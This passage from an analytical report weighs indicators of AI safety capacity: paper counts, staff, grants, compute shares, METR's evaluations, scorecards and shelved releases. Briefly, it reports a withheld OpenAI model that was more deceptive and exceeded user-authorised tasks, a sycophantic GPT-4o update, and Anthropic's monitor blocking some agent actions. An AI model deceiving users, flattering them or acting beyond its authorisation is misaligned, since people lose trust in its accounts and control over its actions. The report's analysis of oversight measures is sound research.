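Stanford HAI's 2026 edition reports a far more sudden change at the six conferences it covers. The number of responsible-AI papers with American authors falls by exactly half in one year, while the number with Chinese authors rises by about 150%. The shares in the table are calculated from Stanford HAI's counts.

| | 2024 (2025 edition) | 2024 (2026 edition) | 2025 (2026 edition) |
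|---|---|---|---|
| All responsible-AI papers | 1,278 | 1,278 | 1,521 |
| United States | 669 | 788 | 394 |
| China | 268 | 322 | 812 |
| American share of papers | 52% | 62% | 26% |
| Chinese share of papers | 21% | 25% | 53% |

Stanford HAI considers the reversal in responsible-AI papers sharp but consistent with China's overall lead in AI papers and citations. That lead cannot explain a change within a year, because China already had it in 2024, when the United States still had more than twice as many responsible-AI papers.

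A real collapse in American research is also implausible. The ten places listed for 2025 add up to 1,811 papers, more than the worldwide total, so Stanford HAI must use full counting here too, which adds a paper to the US count if it has at least one American co-author. For the US count to halve, the number of papers with no American author would have had to rise from 490 to 1,127 in a year.

In its 2025 edition, Stanford HAI credited the United States with 669 papers for 2024 and China with 268. The next edition raised both figures by about a fifth but left the worldwide total and all four subtopic totals unchanged. Stanford HAI must therefore have revised how it assigns papers to countries, or filled in missing affiliations. Neither edition's appendix describes the assignment method.

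Stanford HAI also changed how it checks the papers its keyword search finds. For the 2025 edition, a human team verified all of them. For the 2026 edition, people checked only papers with ambiguous keywords, such as "bias", and a language model checked the rest. Because the 2024 totals did not change, the new procedure probably applies only to the 2025 papers. This makes the 19% growth in the worldwide total less reliable. The new procedure is unlikely to explain the reversal, since the model would have had to reject American papers far more often than Chinese ones.

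A data error would be a simpler explanation. If the two countries' labels were swapped in the 2025 data, the true counts would be 812 for the United States (up 3%) and 394 for China (up 22%), which would look like an ordinary year. The swap would have to be in the data behind both the report's chart and its map of totals for 2019 to 2025. The map's top band ends at 3,900, and adding 812 papers to the American total of 3,158 for 2019 to 2024 would give 3,970.

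Other figures support a real rise in Chinese research. Singapore's count grew from 39 papers in the 2025 edition to 112 in the 2026 edition, and Hong Kong's from 46 to 98. Researchers in both places often write papers with colleagues in mainland China, so their counts would rise if Chinese output did. ETO's growth rates also point to a small Chinese lead by 2025. China may well have caught up, but the halving of American papers is probably an artefact. The two-to-one Chinese lead should not be cited without support from a count whose method for assigning papers to countries is stated.

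### What the counts miss

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares AI safety research with AI ethics research. The ethics papers come from two conferences, AIES and FAccT, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that no peer-reviewed conference is devoted only to AI safety. For safety, they started with 383 papers from an earlier review and added 1,397, nearly four fifths of the total, by searching the work of 35 organisations and a number of individual researchers. They left out blog posts, which rarely have usable metadata, although they acknowledge that researchers often discuss the latest safety work on blogs and forums such as LessWrong.

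The conference study has similar gaps, since it excludes workshop papers, preprints and reports. Some of the topics most closely tied to frontier models hardly appear in it. It found nine papers on control (ways of using an AI system safely even if it has harmful goals), five on model organisms (models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the problem) and three on biological risks. Researchers may avoid publishing detailed tests of whether a model can help make a pathogen, because the results could help an attacker.

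Databases can miss a leading safety lab altogether. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, so they collected research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They left out system cards, which contain many of the labs' tests for dangerous abilities. Stanford HAI notes that its privacy count is probably too low because it misses some research presented at dedicated security conferences, such as the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

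Counts of the labs' own publications produce a different ranking from counts of conference papers. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collected everything on the research blogs of OpenAI and Anthropic and in Google DeepMind's index of papers. For each lab, the table compares this total, which includes research on all subjects, with the conference study's count of safety papers that have at least one author from that lab.

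| Lab | Safety papers at the three conferences, 2019–2026 | All research on the lab's own website |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 107 | 233 papers since 2023 |
| OpenAI | 74 | 59 blog posts, 2016–2025 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 86 blog posts, 2021–2025 |

The conference figures do not show that Anthropic does the least safety work, because it is the youngest of the three labs and publishes much of its safety research on its own website. The figures also depend on how the study assigns credit. Google DeepMind has an author on 107 papers but led only 42. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, ranks first among lead organisations with 48 papers. This is partly because the study can credit MATS as the lead on a paper that mentions it only in the acknowledgments, while a company gets that credit only when its own authors lead the paper.

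*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* also estimates how the safety share of each lab's output has changed, using a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to judge each item from its title alone. The estimated share has fallen steadily at Anthropic, and has risen at OpenAI and, slightly, at Google DeepMind. The essay concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company rests mostly on its work around 2023. Its figures are weak evidence for this because, as the essay acknowledges, a share can fall when a company posts more about other subjects, and Anthropic now has far more products to write about. The essay also warns that a post on a company's blog and an entry in an index of papers are not equivalent.

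None of these counts includes internal work. A lab may test a model for months and publish a few pages about it, or delay a release because of a problem it never describes.

### Whether safety papers make AI safer

Papers labeled as safety research vary greatly in how much they help manage the risks of advanced AI. The conference study used each safety paper's title and abstract to score how centrally it addresses safety, but did not score its relevance to the most severe risks. The researchers thought language models judged that relevance poorly, and found that human judges sometimes disagreed.

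Strauss and colleagues compare the safety problems studied at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities. Safety papers make up 15% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities', calculated from their totals. The companies increasingly concentrate on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on bias now comes almost entirely from universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' deal with high-stakes uses and harms, such as medical advice, misinformation and persuasion.

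Strauss and colleagues attribute this pattern to commercial incentives, since research on the harms of a product in use could damage sales or help people who sue the company. They add that only the companies have the usage records such research needs. But companies can use those records to study and fix problems without publishing a paper. The lack of papers is therefore better evidence that outsiders lack information than that companies neglect these problems.

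Some safety research also makes models more capable. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems from people's judgements of their behaviour, partly to help give machines the right goals. OpenAI later used a version of this method to train ChatGPT to follow instructions, which made it safer and much more useful. In the conference study, 457 of the 2,328 safety papers are about alignment training, the category that includes this kind of work. Without them, safety's share of all the papers would fall from 4.2% to 3.4%.

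*Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, tested whether AI safety benchmarks measure something distinct from general capability. It combined each model's results on standard capability benchmarks into a single score, then measured how closely that score correlated with results on each safety benchmark across models. Many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could therefore report progress on safety after only training a larger model, which the paper calls safetywashing. Other safety benchmarks correlated weakly or negatively with capability. For example, more capable models did worse on a test of hazardous knowledge because they knew more that could help someone build a weapon. The paper proposes that safety research pursue goals that are measurably separate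 from general capability.

That standard may be too strict. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in that respect, even if it improved only because it was made larger. A strong correlation with capability shows that a benchmark is a poor measure of extra safety effort, but the property it measures may still matter. The test also applies to benchmarks rather than papers, so it cannot determine how many safety papers mainly raise capability. Capability and safety also do not always improve together, as Stanford HAI cites recent experiments in which training to improve safety made models less accurate.

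Researchers can also change how they describe their work. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers in the conference study had a link to a safety organisation or funder that the study tracks. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16%. Most of the growth has therefore come from researchers outside the established safety field. Some have probably taken up new problems as language models became more powerful. Others may be presenting familiar work on robustness or model tuning as safety research because the topic now attracts funding and attention. A classifier that uses only titles and abstracts cannot reliably separate the two groups.

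## Measuring safety capacity directly

Safety papers are a by-product of the work that reduces risk, and a lab can do most of that work without publishing. Instead of counting papers, analysts can count the staff, money and compute that go into safety, test how models behave, or look for decisions that safety staff changed. Most of these figures come from the organisations being assessed.

### Staff

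Stephen McAleese, who tracks the size of the field, estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety worldwide, up from about 400 in 2022. Of the 1,100, about 600 worked on technical research and 500 on policy and related work. Google's Gemini 2.5 report credits about three times as many contributors, though many of them probably spent only part of their time on the model.

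McAleese adds up the staff of organisations known to work on safety, which is easy for a nonprofit that lists its employees and hard for a company. In August 2024 Google DeepMind's safety and alignment team wrote that it had grown by 39% in the previous year and by 37% so far that year, but did not give its size. The same month Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that OpenAI's staff working on the long-term risks of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. That is one person's recollection, and it depends on who counts as safety staff. Someone who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests could be classed as safety or product staff, so a lab can raise its safety headcount by renaming jobs.

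### Funding and national institutes

Philanthropists funded much of the early AI safety research. The largest of these funders, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), offered $40 million for technical safety research in February 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute opened a £15 million fund for alignment research that July.

Adding up such announcements can count the same money twice because funders often pay into one another's programmes. For example, the US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme included money from Open Philanthropy, which would appear in both funders' totals. Grants also leave out what labs spend on safety themselves. They are more useful for judging the organisations that check the labs. METR, an evaluator, sought about $5 million for each of its three main workstreams in 2026, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025).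 The total of about $15 million is less than 0.2% of the $9.7 billion that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent in 2025.

Stanford HAI's map of government AI testing bodies lists institutes as operational in Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Israel, newly launched in India and France, and in development in Canada, South Korea, Germany and Brazil. The list is already unreliable. Canada and South Korea both launched their institutes in November 2024. The body it lists for France, Current AI, is a partnership that funds public-interest AI, while the French safety institute is called INESIA.

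Counting institutes also gives equal weight to very different bodies. Britain's institute has had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years, which is less than a tenth as much per year. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. The European Commission's AI Office has more than 125 staff, but many of them work on AI policy other than frontier risks.

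A larger budget does not mean more legal power. The AI Office can enforce the EU's AI Act, whereas the British institute depends largely on labs' voluntary cooperation. How quickly an institute works may be a better sign of its capacity than its budget or legal power. The British and American institutes published joint tests of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot announced it. They could do this only because they already had the staff and the tests.

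### Compute for safety

Safety research on large models needs chips, and a company can relabel jobs as safety work more easily than it can relabel chips. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team for "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It pledged the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never given it anything close to 20%.

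OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute to its Superalignment team covered only compute secured by July 2023, so the team's share would have shrunk as the company secured more, even if it had kept the pledge. If a lab with 100,000 chips made such a promise and had a million chips two years later, the promised 20,000 would be 2% of its stock. OpenAI published neither its total compute nor the team's share, so the public learned about the shortfall from people inside or leaving the company.

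In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The estimate came days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how labs divide their compute. Anthropic regards compute as one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research, according to Wheatley's (2026) *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

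Anthropic's 6% is not directly comparable to OpenAI's 20% because it excludes the compute used to serve customers. According to Epoch AI's data, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of $6.8 billion on all compute. If 6% of that training spending had gone to safety, it would have come to about $250 million, or 3.6% of all compute spending. That is still almost three times the British institute's annual budget.

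One week is also a short sample, because the share would drop whenever a large training run started, even if safety researchers kept all their chips. The share depends on what counts as safety work, so a lab that reclassified alignment training as safety would report a higher share without changing the work it does.

Anthropic adds that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share does not represent its whole safety effort, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. This caveat is reasonable, though it is also convenient for a company with a low share. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor measures like this one. The share would become one of the better indicators of safety capacity if other labs used the same definition and outsiders checked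 it over a full year.

### An outside evaluator inside a lab

METR has already had unusual access to Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly half a person-year in total. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

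METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. Scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other reasonable choices in the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

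These findings about capability also affect how much safety capacity Anthropic needs. If models improve at twice the old rate, they will have improved twice as much by the time a safety team reports on a new risk it took three months to study.

The assessment also showed the limits of outside checking. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR controlled its methods and conclusions while Anthropic controlled the evidence. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

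The same access let METR compare Anthropic's public account of risk with its private one. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Its private report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, Brinsa reports. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This is more direct evidence of how well a lab judges its own risks than counts of staff or papers.

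### Safety results at release

Most outside evaluations involve less access. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed the model's ability to do AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests during ten business days of access. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text for the model's system card. A simple count of outside evaluations would give this one the same weight as the autumn assessment.

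Labs rarely publish safety results that outsiders can compare. Stanford HAI checked whether the developers of seven leading models had reported results on nine common capability benchmarks and nine safety or responsible-AI benchmarks. Its charts show that they reported 36 of 63 possible capability results but only five of 63 safety results. Three of those five are for Claude Opus 4.5, one is for GPT-5.2 and one is for Mistral 3 Large.

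The blanks do not prove that the other labs skipped safety testing. Stanford HAI notes that these labs run internal evaluations and try to break their own models, but seldom report results on a shared set of tests. Most of the listed tests also date from 2024 or earlier, so a lab may have replaced them with harder ones. Some of the listed tests measure dangerous abilities, such as hacking in Cybench, so a high score on them is a warning sign.

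When results do exist, they hardly separate the leading labs. HELM Safety averages several tests, including ones on social bias, harassment, and whether a model refuses harmless requests, and most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98. AILuminate, which covers 12 kinds of hazard, has rated small models such as Gemma 2 9B and Phi-4 "very good", though they are too weak to pose the risks that concern frontier labs. A separate AILuminate test measures how models respond to attempts to trick them into unsafe answers, and nearly every model scores lower on it than under normal use. These scores are probably more relevant, but the published chart identifies the models only by number, so it can't be used to compare labs.

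The AI Incident Database's count of real-world harms would be a poor guide to whether any lab has become better at managing frontier risks. The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, but the total rises as more people use AI. Many incidents involve fraudsters using ordinary tools, as when scammers impersonated the Chinese actor Jin Dong with fake videos. The database's editors also work largely from English-language media.

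### What scorecards reward

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, publishes the best-known scorecard of labs, the AI Safety Index. Its staff collect evidence on several dozen indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. A panel of outside experts grades each company in each area, and FLI averages the grades, counting an A as 4 points. The table lists the overall scores from December 2025 alongside scores from that month's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures only what developers disclose.

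| Company | FLI grade | FLI score (out of 4.3) | Transparency score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.67 | 46 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.31 | 35 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.08 | 41 |
| xAI | D | 1.17 | 14 |
| Meta | D | 1.10 | 31 |
| DeepSeek | D | 1.02 | 32 |
| Alibaba | D− | 0.98 | 26 |

The rank correlation between the two scores is 0.71. With seven companies, unrelated rankings would produce a coefficient this far from zero about one time in eleven. Labs that take safety seriously may also disclose more, but the scorecard partly measures disclosure by design, because its graders can credit only the practices they know about. In the July 2025 edition, one indicator was whether a company had engaged with FLI's survey. The scorecard does include measures of performance, such as HELM Safety, but the companies' scores on those are so close together that differences in disclosure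 can separate them more.

A lab with strong but secret safety work would therefore get a low grade, and a lab could raise its grade by publishing a plan it could not carry out. Such scoring gives labs a useful incentive to be more open, but it can mislead badly as a measure of capacity. IBM scored 95 on the transparency index, more than twice Anthropic's score, yet it has no frontier model whose risks it must manage. FLI's grades in individual domains are more informative than its averages. In July 2025 no company scored above a D for existential safety, so even the most open labs did not convince the panel that they had a credible plan for controlling much more powerful systems.

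### Whether safety staff can change decisions

A large safety team achieves little if managers can ignore it. Formal powers are easy to look up but can be weaker than they seem. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

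Decisions in which a company gives something up are better evidence. Reuters (September 2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI (November 2026) says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

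The decision suggests that safety tests at OpenAI can stop a release. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its other tests and user trials looked good. It withdrew the update days later.

The 2026 decision also has a commercial explanation, since a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product. A delay to a model that customers liked would be stronger evidence of the safety staff's authority. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Outsiders would need the test results for both models to know whether OpenAI had fixed the problems or only reduced them enough to pass.

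On 9 October, between those two events, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press (October 2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR took place, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

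Deciding between these accounts would require seeing the communications with METR and the rules that the researchers allegedly broke. If they mishandled secrets, enforcing the rules may protect the trust that labs need to open up to evaluators. If they were doing their job, the remaining staff have learned that it is dangerous to be candid with outsiders, and OpenAI's safety capacity has fallen by much more than the loss of three people would suggest. A headcount would show the same small drop either way.

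Labs could make the authority of safety staff easier to measure by publishing how often those staff recommended a delay or restriction and how often managers agreed. The agreement rate could still mislead, because staff who expect a refusal may stop making recommendations.

### When AI does the safety research

Headcounts also measure safety capacity less well now that AI agents do some of the work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes how agents at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. IT之家 reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude helped produce that estimate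 by studying how the work was done and rating how much of it AI led.

When AI agents can run experiments and write them up, a lab with 50 safety researchers and plenty of chips may do more safety research than one with 200 researchers and few chips. Paper counts also become less reliable, because agents make papers easy to produce and the number then depends on compute and on how much the lab chooses to publish. Compute becomes a better indicator of safety effort than it was when people did all the work. The greater role of compute also weakens Anthropic's argument that safety research needs little of it.

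People still matter most where the problem is hard to define. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could pick the better proposal in 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. An agent can improve a metric that someone has already chosen, but current models are poor at judging which problems deserve the effort. The number of experienced people who can make that judgement may now be a more useful measure than total headcount.

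Those people also have to supervise the agents. According to IT之家, Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that its live monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 actions. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses many violations. To tell which, a lab would have to plant known violations and report how many the monitor caught.

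### Rating the safety indicators

The ratings below use the same five tests as the capability table. Here, construct validity means how well an indicator measures a lab's or country's ability to find, reduce and manage the risks of advanced AI.

| Indicator | Coverage | Construct validity | Lag | Resistance to gaming | Distinguishing labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | Poor: omit internal work | Poor | One to two years | Poor | Poor |
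| Safety staff | Poor: labs rarely publish totals | Fair, but weakening as AI does more of the work | Months | Poor: labs can rename jobs | Fair, if definitions match |
| Grants for safety | Fair: omit labs' own spending | Fair for outside organisations, poor for labs | Months to years | Fair: announcements can overlap | None |
| Institute budgets and staff | Fair | Fair for countries, but omit legal powers | About a year | Good | None |
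| Safety share of compute | Poor: one lab, one week | Good, if outsiders check it | Weeks | Poor without checks | Good, if labs share a definition |
| Outside evaluations | Poor: depend on the lab's consent | Good with deep access, fair otherwise | Weeks to months | Fair: labs can redact or edit | Fair |
| Safety benchmarks | Poor: labs report few shared tests | Poor at the frontier | Weeks | Poor | Poor: scores bunch together |
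| Scorecards | Fair: major labs only | Fair: mix disclosure with performance | Months | Fair: publishing plans raises grades | Good for broad groups, poor for close rivals |
| Incident counts | Fair: favour English-language news | Poor | Months | Fair | Poor |
| Costly decisions, such as shelving a model | Poor: rare and often secret | Good, once commercial motives are ruled out | Days to months | Good | Fair |
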